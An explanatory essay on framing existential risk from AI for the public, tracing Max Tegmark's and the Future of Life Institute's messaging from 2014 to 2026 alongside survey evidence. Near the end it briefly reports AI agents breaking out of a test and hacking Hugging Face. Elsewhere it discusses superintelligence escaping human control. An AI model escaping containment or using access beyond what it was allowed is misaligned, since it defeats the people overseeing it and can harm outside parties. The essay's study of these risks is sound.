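# How scientists tell the public about existential risk from AI: emphasising catastrophe or opportunity

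## What is the choice between warning of catastrophe and promising benefit?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and drastically worse off. Many of the scientists who take this possibility seriously also expect AI to bring great benefits in medicine, science and material wealth. When they speak to the public, they must choose whether to open with the danger and ask for safeguards against it, or open with the benefits and present the same safeguards as the way to reach them. Max Tegmark has faced this choice in public since 2014. He is a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

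The choice has become more pressing. In November 2026, Mother Jones reported that warnings from people who fear an AI takeover had grown far more urgent within a few weeks (*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*). The magazine added that many premises of their arguments "remain hotly contested".

### Existential risk and superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into use in 2002 to describe any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition also covers a future where people survive but permanently lose control over their own affairs, for instance to machines.

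This is a much higher bar than "catastrophic", which often appears beside it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, in which 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks. The experts thought that, if things continue as usual, 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be one of the worst disasters in modern history, but it is about one eight-thousandth of the world's population, so it would be badly wrong to present the finding as a forecast of extinction.

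Most arguments for existential risk from AI turn on superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans at almost all mental tasks. The worry is that developers do not fully control what goals a system acquires in training. A system with the wrong goals does limited damage as long as people can notice the problem and switch it off, but they may be unable to do so if the system is much better than they are at planning, persuasion and engineering. Few researchers believe that such a system exists today. In an online poll of 103 researchers run by the outlet Cybernews in October 2026 and reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 5.9% thought so.

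### Two kinds of framing

Framing a subject means emphasising some aspects of it, which suggests what the problem is and what should be done about it. Every short message does this, because its writer has to leave nearly everything out. But researchers use "framing" for two rather different things, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

Equivalence framing means stating the same fact in different ways. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard demonstration in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read that 400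 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. Saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die, so both groups had the same options, described to the first group in terms of lives saved and to the second in terms of lives lost.

AI researchers are subject to similar effects. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some had to name the year by which the chance would reach a given level, such as 50%, while others had to give the chance for particular years. Both questions measure how the same probability changes over time, so the answers should agree. However, the 50% point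 was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

In emphasis framing, the speaker chooses which true facts to put first, rather than how to word the same fact. A politician arguing for a new railway can talk about shorter journeys or about cleaner air. A listener who cares about air quality but not journey times has good reason to respond only to the speech about cleaner air.

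The choice between warning about AI and promising benefit from it is mostly of this second kind, because campaigners vary the subject of their message. Hardly anyone campaigns on the difference an equivalence frame would use, between "a 10% chance of catastrophe" and "a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe". The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which AI experts and public figures signed in 2023, ranks reducing extinction risk from AI as a global priority, next to pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't mention cures or prosperity. This report calls such a message a catastrophe frame because it leads with the harm AI could do at the largest scale. An opportunity frame leads with the good future and treats safety as the way to reach it.

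The distinction affects how experiments should be interpreted. If Tversky and Kahneman's respondents change their answer, the wording caused the change, which is hard to defend as reasoning. But people who read about extinction may answer differently from people who read about cures simply because they learned something different. An experimenter who compares two such messages changes both the information and the tone, and needs further work to find out which one affected the answers.

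### One set of beliefs, two messages

Suppose a scientist holds four beliefs. Superintelligence may arrive within a few decades. Under control, it could end diseases and poverty that have defeated every earlier effort. There is perhaps one chance in ten that it destroys humanity or disempowers it for good. Governments could lower that chance by demanding proof of safety before anyone builds it. In a catastrophe frame, the scientist might write:

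> Companies are racing to build machines that outthink us at everything, and no one knows how to control them. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that these machines will end human life or permanently take away our control over our future. Governments should demand proof of safety before anyone builds them.

In an opportunity frame, the same scientist might write:

> AI could help us cure diseases that have gone uncured for centuries and lift every country out of poverty. We can have that future if we build AI carefully. Governments should demand proof of safety before anyone builds machines smarter than us, so that we get these benefits and keep them.

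The scientist believes every sentence in both messages, and both make the same policy request. But the first doesn't explain why anyone would want to build such machines, or mention that the scientist thinks a good outcome is more likely than not. A reader could fairly conclude that nobody should ever build them, which goes further than the scientist's own view. The second message conveys the danger only through the words "with care". A reader can't tell whether carelessness would lead to a few years' delay or human extinction, and might want governments to hurry. Both messages also omit that many of the scientist's colleagues think the danger is far lower.

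A message can be literally true and still mislead, so a stricter test of honesty is whether readers would feel misled on learning what the writer left out. By that test, the opportunity message leaves out something more important, because a one in ten chance of extinction would change most people's view of nearly any project. The catastrophe message has a different problem, which is that its most striking claim is a numerical judgement that nobody can check against past cases.

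### Awareness, risk perception, support and action

Whether a frame works depends on the writer's aim. The modest aim is awareness, meaning that people have heard of the danger. A writer may instead want to change risk perception, which is how likely and how serious people judge the danger to be. Advocates usually want support for a particular policy, such as a licence for the largest AI systems. Some messages are meant to produce action, such as writing to a legislator, donating, voting or changing career.

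The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement shows why a message should be judged by its aim. Its organisers explained that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they kept the text short to overcome this. They wanted to make the subject respectable to discuss. Whether readers came to favour a particular law would be a poor measure of the statement's success, because it doesn't propose one.

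A message can achieve one aim without advancing the others. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The essay focuses on the gap between what people say they believe and how they behave. Part of that gap is easy to explain, because one person giving up a chatbot does not make extinction any less likely. People may lack a response that they think would help. Researchers use the term "efficacy" for the belief that a response would work and that one is able to carry it out. Efficacy is central to research on fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade by describing a threat.

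How likely people think an AI development is can be unrelated to how they feel about it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate statements, drawn from a list of 71, about what AI might do in the next decade. Respondents judged how likely each development was, how risky, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. Perceived risk and perceived benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in the overall judgement, and benefit was somewhat the stronger predictor (a standardised coefficient of 0.71, against −0.50 for risk). Expected likelihood had no significant relation to it. This is a correlation across many scenarios, most of them far milder than extinction, so it cannot show what effect a message would have. But it gives reason to doubt that persuading people that something is coming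 will, on its own, change how they feel about it.

### How divided AI researchers are

A scientist who warns the public about AI usually speaks as one of the experts, so the scientist's authority depends on what other experts think. The longest-running evidence of their views comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals.

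The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Grace and colleagues report that 68% thought machines that outdo humans at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts wrote that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". The imaginary scientist with two messages is therefore fairly ordinary in the field.

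The latest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026 from responses collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in a Hungarian financial outlet, gives the main figures. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 49% put it below 10%. A speaker who reports only one of these two percentages is making the kind of framing choice that Tversky and Kahneman studied.

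Researchers who agreed on the danger could still disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. But 72% favoured more safety research.

Critics doubt that the extinction figures mean much. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 question, and relayed the complaint that talk of speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. In mid-2024 they instead asked 4,260 researchers an open question about what one thing about AI worried them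 most. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at about 11%, and 87% of the sample thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 the project used four differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction, and the median answer was 5% on three of them and 10% on the fourth. The result therefore did not depend on one loaded sentence. But all four questions required a number, which was O'Donovan and colleagues' deeper objection. The 3% figure probably leaves out some answers about the same danger, because O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4%. The two results are compatible, because a person can think a catastrophe fairly unlikely, worry more from day to day about other things, and still want precautions against it.

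Neither survey represents the whole field. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied to the latest edition, and O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. Both surveys also predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. Unfamiliarity with AI safety may explain part of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), whose title uses the field's slang for a person's estimate of the chance of disaster, reports that many skilled AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. That would be a reason to give some of the low estimates less weight, although people who know those ideas well may have sought them out because they were already worried.

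A scientist can accurately say that about half of the researchers who answered a large survey put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or higher, but not that AI researchers expect a disaster, that it is what worries most of them, or that as a group they want development to slow down. Most researchers are hopeful, but an opportunity message such as "scientists are optimistic about AI" would conceal that nearly half of the optimists in 2023 saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

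## How has Max Tegmark presented AI risk since 2014?

Publications by Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) have described both the danger and the promise of AI since 2014, and in 2023 Tegmark still used many of the same sentences for each. The biggest changes were in which he put first and how much he asked people to do. In 2018 he was inviting audiences to help create an "age of amazement", while he now regularly warns that AI could drive humanity extinct. He and FLI also later began to promise the benefits from a different kind of AI.

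### A warning for the public and a hopeful letter for researchers

The earliest of these texts is *Stephen Hawking* (2014), an article in The Independent that Tegmark wrote with Hawking, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It was published on 1 May, while *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas. The article opens with a warning that dismissing such machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. It then turns to the benefits. Human intelligence has produced everything civilisation has to offer, the four wrote, so machines that magnify it might help to end war, disease and poverty. They said that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but "it might also be the last".

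The four scientists compared humanity to people who hear from a superior alien civilisation that it will arrive in a few decades, and who reply that they will leave the lights on. They asked for very little, considering how serious this sounds. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes, including FLI, was studying the problem, and suggested that everyone think about what they could do. In a version quoted in Wei's blog post *We should take Skynet seriously*, they addressed this to all of us, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals". Moss (2014), in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, summarised the article as a call for more research.

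FLI held its launch event at MIT on 24 May. In *FLI launch event @ MIT*, Tegmark (2014) described the subject as "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks" and promised a discussion of how to "improve the chances of reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks". The newspaper article ends with the same words. The evening covered synthetic biology and personal genetics as well as AI. Of the five speakers, only Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was to discuss the long-term future of AI.

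In January 2015 the institute brought leading AI researchers from universities and companies, along with experts in economics, law and ethics, to Puerto Rico for a conference on "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), no journalists attended and nobody could share another participant's remarks without permission. The organisers hoped this would make the discussion more candid.

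The open letter that followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is the gentlest text in the series. Much of it describes recent progress in the field. It repeats the newspaper article's sentence about civilisation and human intelligence almost word for word, but leaves out war from the list of things AI might end, keeping disease and poverty. It also omits the warning that came next in the article, that success might be the last event in history. The letter does not contain the word "risk", and its strongest term for possible problems is "pitfalls". The institute asked for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", by which it meant that they should do what we want. Tegmark, Russell and Daniel Dewey also wrote a longer list of research topics, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial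 Intelligence* (2016), which starts from the "unprecedented benefits" that AI could bring.

A researcher could sign the letter without accepting that AI is an existential risk. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on 11 January. The first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, among them all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time a magazine for AI researchers printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories included both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his career warning that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who has dismissed such fears.

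FLI's letter did not mention existential catastrophes, although the institute was open about its aim of preventing them. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported at the time that the institute worked "to mitigate existential risks to humanity". The campaign also reported that the entrepreneur Elon Musk was giving $10 million, through FLI, for the kind of research that he and the other signatories wanted.

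Tegmark was blunter with the general public that year. In the Scientific American interview *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* (2015), he imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric plant who finds an anthill in the area to be flooded. This person has nothing against ants but floods them anyway, and Tegmark wanted to make sure that humanity did not end up as the ants. He also said that the machines people worried about did not exist yet and might be 20, 50 or 100 years away. The interviewer picked out the most colourful passages, so the whole conversation may have been calmer. Still, Tegmark was using alarming images more than seven years before he called for a pause.

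### A frightening film and an inspiring talk

Tegmark's book *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* came out in August 2017. It opens with a story about a secretive team that builds a superhuman AI, makes a fortune with it and gradually takes over the world. Tegmark leaves open whether this turns out well. Later he describes a dozen possible futures. In some, people and machines live together in comfort, and in others machines replace humanity. He wrote for a general audience and mainly wanted readers to think about which future they would prefer.

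In November of the same year, FLI and Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short and deliberately frightening film. A company executive demonstrates on stage a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills with a small explosive charge. Soon swarms of these drones are killing politicians and students, and nobody knows who sent them. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the necessary technologies already exist, but that there is still time to prevent this future. Campaigners who wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons showed the film at a United Nations meeting in Geneva.

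So FLI was using fear more than five years before the pause letter, although about a different danger. The drones in *Slaughterbots* do what their owners want, whereas the existential worry is mainly about machines that don't, so the film doesn't show that FLI was already willing to frighten people about superintelligence. It does suggest that FLI's tone depended partly on what it was asking for. FLI wrote about benefits when it wanted researchers to take up a new subject, and showed killings when it wanted governments to ban something. In most of its later texts FLI asks for a delay or a ban, and most of them are alarming.

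The 2018 TED talk is the best evidence for seeing Tegmark as an optimist. In the transcript, Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he begins with the universe becoming aware of itself and the hope that technology will help life flourish for billions of years. He then compares AI to a rocket, which needs power, steering and a destination. He also pictures human tasks as a landscape, where the height of the ground represents how hard a task is for machines and a rising sea represents what they can already do. When the water covers everything, we have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all tasks. Superintelligence might follow quickly if AI then took over improving AI.

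Tegmark presented safety as part of steering AI. People usually learn from mistakes, he said, as when car accidents led them to invent traffic lights and seat belts. But with nuclear weapons or AGI, he argued, we may get only one attempt, so we have to plan ahead. He told the audience that people sometimes accused him of "Luddite scaremongering", but that at MIT they call it "safety engineering". Before the Apollo 11 mission, NASA thought through everything that could go wrong so that the flight would succeed, and Tegmark wanted the same for AGI. He also called for an end to lethal autonomous weapons, for everyone to share in the wealth that AI creates, and for much more safety research.

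Tegmark discusses the danger only briefly in the talk. He explains that people wiped out the West African black rhino because they were smarter and had different goals, not because they hated rhinos, and that humanity should not put itself in the rhinos' position. He mentions AI causing human extinction only in the last four minutes, and when he sums up the dangers, he lists it last, after dictatorship, inequality and surveillance. He spends far longer on the future AI could bring. He says a "friendly" superintelligence that shares human values could end disease, poverty and crime, and leave humanity limited only by the laws of physics. He even warns against having too little technology, because without it an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe humanity out.

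### Danger first in 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its AI model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reversed the order and put the risks before the benefits. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) begins with "profound risks to society and humanity". Four questions follow, about propaganda, job losses, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and losing control of our civilisation. The benefits appear only in the final paragraph, which describes a flourishing future and a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems they already have.

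In this letter, FLI asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would agree on safety rules, while governments worked on new regulators, audits and liability for harm. This went far beyond asking for more research, though the institute stressed that other AI development could continue. Even this letter does not use the word "extinction" in its main text.

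Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the head of the AI company Stability AI. FLI's newsletter that month, Akhil's *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (2023), also had an item on why the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition are relevant today. In both documents, written in 1945, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb urged American leaders not to drop it on Japan without warning.

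A month after the pause letter, Tegmark (2023) published *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* in TIME magazine. The essay starts with a hypothetical asteroid on its way to Earth, which half of all astronomers give at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He then writes that half of AI researchers give AI the same odds. The title refers to the 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect an asteroid but cannot get anyone to take it seriously. For most of the essay, Tegmark lists reasons people give for not acting, such as "There is no asteroid" and "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable", and replies to each.

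The statistic is weaker than the comparison makes it sound. It comes from a 2022 survey in which AI Impacts asked AI researchers about extinction together with a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The researchers were also giving their best guess, whereas astronomers can calculate an orbit.

The essay also repeated the rhino example, with the same explanation, and the 2014 idea that civilisation is a product of intelligence. Tegmark had opened his 2018 talk with the promise of life flourishing for billions of years and spreading through the cosmos. He used nearly the same words in the essay, but placed them near the end and stressed that the promise holds only "if it's aligned", meaning if the machine's goals match ours. In 2018 he had used the asteroid as a reason to develop technology, whereas in the essay he used it to represent the danger from AI. His request was "We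 need more time", and he addressed it to a general public that he believed hardly ever heard about superintelligence because scientists, companies and journalists were reluctant to discuss it.

Later that year, TIME asked Tegmark by email how the situation differed from what he would have predicted five years earlier. He answered that AI had become powerful faster than he expected and that regulation had come more slowly. His biggest concern was that humanity would go extinct in the coming decades. In a second TED talk, according to Video Highlight's summary *How to Keep AI Under Control*, he recalled his warning of five years before and admitted that things had gone even worse than he had expected. Forecasts that used to put AGI decades away now put it only a few years off.

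This explanation fits most of the texts. If AGI is fifty years away, it makes sense to ask scientists for research, and there is little need to alarm anyone else. If it is a few years away and governments have done almost nothing, research alone may come too late. Tegmark could therefore have become much more worried without changing his mind about what AI can do, for good or ill. But this doesn't explain why he and his co-authors led with a warning in 2014, or why the second TED talk is so hopeful.

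TED advertises that talk as an "optimistic vision", and much of it describes how people might build AI that they can trust. A person writes down exactly what a piece of software should do, and a powerful AI writes the software along with a mathematical proof that it meets the description. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people would not have to trust the AI, only a simple program that checks its proofs. In a small example Tegmark gave, a neural network learned addition from data, an AI tool turned what it had learned into an ordinary computer program, and a verification tool proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Addition is easy to define, but nobody knows how to define "does not harm people" as exactly. Tegmark accepted that the method needed time and work, and he wanted a pause in the race to superintelligence, though not in AI as a whole.

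FLI's description of itself had meanwhile become more hopeful. In 2015 it described itself as working to mitigate existential risks. In October 2023, the *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023) for a US Senate forum introduced FLI by the benefits it wanted to realise. Tegmark also compared AI to an asteroid that year.

### From superintelligence to tools

In May 2025 Tegmark and three of his students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, as The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports. The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist who approved the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton later said he approved the test after calculating the odds of a runaway reaction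 at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark calculated the Compton constant for AI at 90%. He hoped that agreement among several companies on a figure would create the political will for global safety rules.

The 90% isn't comparable to the 10% median in AI Impacts' latest survey, because it assumes that someone builds such a system, while the researchers surveyed also had to consider whether that would happen. It is also far less solid than a calculation about the atmosphere, because physicists in 1945 had a good theory of nuclear reactions and no one has a comparable theory of how a machine much smarter than people would behave. Tegmark had already argued in 2018 that engineers should work out in advance what could go wrong, though his example then was a flight to the Moon rather than the bomb he used in 2025.

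On 22 October 2025, FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. This call is the single sentence of the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The paragraph of context above it begins with the "unprecedented health and prosperity" that AI tools may bring, and lists human extinction last among its concerns.

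AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, Prince Harry, and the conservative activist Steve Bannon. The best-known signatories in 2015 came mostly from AI research and technology companies, but in 2025 they also came from churches, the military, politics and film. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

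The statement also reflects a change in how Tegmark described AI's benefits, which is missing from the story of the optimist turned alarmist. In 2018, the greatest wonders he described came from a friendly superintelligence. In his second TED talk, he said that many of AI's benefits do not require one. By 2025 this had become a central argument for FLI, which held that people would give up little by forbidding superintelligence because controllable tools that solve specific problems could still bring new cures and scientific discoveries. In Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre contrasted the tools that many people want for science and medicine with the smarter-than-human AI that companies are racing to build.

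Tegmark has made the same promise. According to MIT News, he told a CNBC podcast that "we can have almost everything that we're excited about with AI" if sellers of powerful systems first had to meet basic safety standards. This is a large promise, though smaller than the one he made in 2018, when he spoke of life spreading through the cosmos. It depends on tools being able to deliver most of the benefits without becoming dangerous themselves, which nobody has yet shown.

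### Children, work and family in 2026

In 2026 FLI began to talk to American voters about their own lives. On 9 February it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) lists Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina as the first states. One advertisement praises the hands that built America, and its narrator says that no machine can be proud of its work or bring up a son to know right from wrong. In another, described in *Protect what's human* (Combs), the narrator wonders whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us".

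The lines that Hardin and Combs quote are about harms that people can picture in their own lives, such as losing a job or seeing a child become attached to a chatbot. They don't mention superintelligence or extinction. One of the campaign's supporters, Megan Garcia, sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The campaign asks for "common-sense" safety standards but gives little detail. Aguirre insisted that it was pro-human and not against technology, but the quoted lines don't mention any benefits of AI. The advertisements therefore fit neither a catastrophe frame nor an opportunity frame.

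*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a longer text from the Future of Life Institute, is dated New Orleans, 26–28 January. It describes a choice between two paths. One is a "race to replace", in which AI replaces people as companions and carers, then in most jobs, and finally in making decisions. On the other, controllable tools strengthen families and communities and help create "unprecedented health and prosperity", a phrase FLI had already used in the superintelligence statement.

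Thirty-three principles follow. The third repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. Others would require companies to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts before release, and powerful AI systems to have an off-switch. The word "extinction" does not appear.

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. They include Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American federation of trade unions, added a statement supporting the spirit of the principles but asking for work to be central to the debate. Parents worried about chatbots and scientists worried about extinction can both sign this text, much as Yudkowsky and LeCun could both sign the 2015 letter.

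The campaign's launch announcement quotes Aguirre rather than Tegmark, who has continued to talk about the larger danger. He spoke to Democracy Now! for *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* (2026) at the end of July, days after OpenAI admitted that experimental AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tegmark called the incident a "canary in the coal mine" because it had done no enormous harm but gave an idea of what machines with their own goals might do. He said that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose and "take the rest of the world with them". He also wanted a rule against AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement.

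In the same interview he complained that a health inspector could stop him from selling sandwiches if there were rats in his kitchen, but not from releasing an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds or superintelligent robots that he didn't know how to control. He said that if AI companies had to meet safety standards, as restaurants and drug makers do, they could concentrate on curing cancer instead of replacing people. He also told the presenters that people should ask what they want to happen with AI rather than what will happen, which had been the theme of his TED talk eight years earlier.

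FLI has also continued the campaign for which it made *Slaughterbots*. In September 2026, it reported co-sponsoring a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called on governments to start negotiations in November on an autonomous weapons treaty.

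## Why do some scientists and organisations lead with a hopeful future?

Max Tegmark compares humanity to a student choosing a career when he explains why people should start with the future they want. He made the comparison in July 2022, less than nine months before the pause letter, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers (Wiblin and Harris, *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, 2022).

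### A destination to steer towards

When students come to Tegmark for advice, he first asks what future excites them. If a student could only name things that might go wrong, such as cancer, a road accident or murder, he would think she was planning terribly. She would end up a "paranoid hypochondriac", he said, without improving her odds. He wants her to say where she hopes to be, and then discuss the obstacles.

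Tegmark thinks humanity behaves like the frightened student, because nearly every film about the future is dystopian and the news moves from one crisis to the next. He wrote *Life 3.0* partly to change this. He didn't want to leave choosing the future to "tech nerds" like himself, since knowing how to train a neural network doesn't mean knowing what makes people happy.

Tegmark's comparison gives limited support for leading with hope. He was criticising a student who only lists dangers, but a scientist who warns about AI can still have a good future in mind. Most students can also change course if they choose badly, whereas Tegmark had argued in 2018 that humanity may get only one attempt at AGI, which would be a good reason to begin with whatever could be fatal. A student whose doctor has just found a tumour should deal with that before choosing a career. The advice therefore fits best if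 the danger is small or far away, and Tegmark was already becoming less sure that it was far away. He also offered no evidence that hope makes people act, a question researchers have studied mainly in health and climate messages.

FLI had made a related argument in the December 2018 podcast episode *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond*. Tegmark said that technology is morally neutral, since the same fire can warm your home or burn down your neighbour's. He thought people had focused so much on making technology powerful that they had neglected how to steer it and where to go, and he said FLI's core goal was to bring attention back to both. The host, Ariel Conn, said that FLI works on existential risks because it is confident that a wonderful future lies beyond them, not because it expects a tragic end. In the accompanying post, *Planning for Existential Hope* (Conn, 2018), she added that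 society must first determine what its collective future should be.

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, was one of Conn's guests. She said that finding one utopia that suits everyone is hard and perhaps impossible. She preferred a framework in which people with different interests can cooperate freely, so that nobody has to choose a future for everyone else. Another guest, Gaia Dempsey, recommended worldbuilding, a technique from fiction and games in which groups invent a future world in detail, because it allows many visions at once. Both proposals are still hopeful, but they largely give up the idea of a single future that everyone shares.

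People may find it easier to agree on what they want to avoid than on what they want. A socialist and a libertarian want very different societies, but neither wants humanity to die out. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry both signed FLI's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, though they would be unlikely to agree on a detailed picture of the good life. But agreeing on what to avoid doesn't settle what to do after avoiding it, so Tegmark's question about the destination remains.

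Josh Clark, who had just made a series about existential risks called *The End of the World*, said on the podcast that many people hesitated to listen because they expected it to be a "downer". This is a small piece of evidence for leading with hope. But Clark's own experience is some evidence for emphasising the danger, because he started out merely curious and came to care much more about humanity by learning how close it might be to catastrophe.

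### Winning over the people who build AI

In its early years FLI had a more practical reason to sound hopeful, because only AI researchers could do the technical work it called for in its 2015 letter. Researchers who hear that their field may end humanity can easily take this as an accusation, which gives them a reason to defend the field instead of examining the problem. Presenting safety as part of building AI well lets them work on it without admitting fault.

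In 2022, Tegmark was still cautious, telling Wiblin and Harris that AI could create great abundance or a terrible concentration of power. He said nobody should blame his "AI research friends" for not having solved this by themselves. He saw it as a problem for economists, political scientists and everyone else too.

A message that nobody objects to may not commit anyone to much. Yann LeCun, who dismisses existential fears, could sign the 2015 letter and carry on as before. Seven years later, Tegmark said he had hoped for slower progress, with systems that people understood. Instead, companies had built what he called "humongous black boxes", with so much money at stake that he found it hard to imagine humanity stopping to make them safe. The letter called for research and research followed, so it would be unfair to call it a failure on these grounds. But goodwill among researchers did not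 give Tegmark the extra time he wanted, and his next big letter called for a pause.

### Existential hope

The phrase "existential hope" comes from two Oxford researchers who were trying to define existential risk. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) thought Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires a permanent loss of humanity's potential, gave no clear answer in some cases. They imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. If humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, yet it would be strange to say that nothing terrible happened when the regime took over.

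They proposed instead to define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, permanent dictatorship is worth nothing, and freedom is certain at first. If a regime takes over and leaves a 5% chance of escape, the expected value falls from 100 to 5. That is an existential catastrophe, even though humanity has survived. If the chance of escape then disappears, the expected value falls from 5 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe.

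But if people overthrow the regime, the expected value jumps from 5 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Their example from history is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future. Existential hope is the chance of such an event, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves also treats the idea as a natural inverse (*Concepts of existential catastrophe*).

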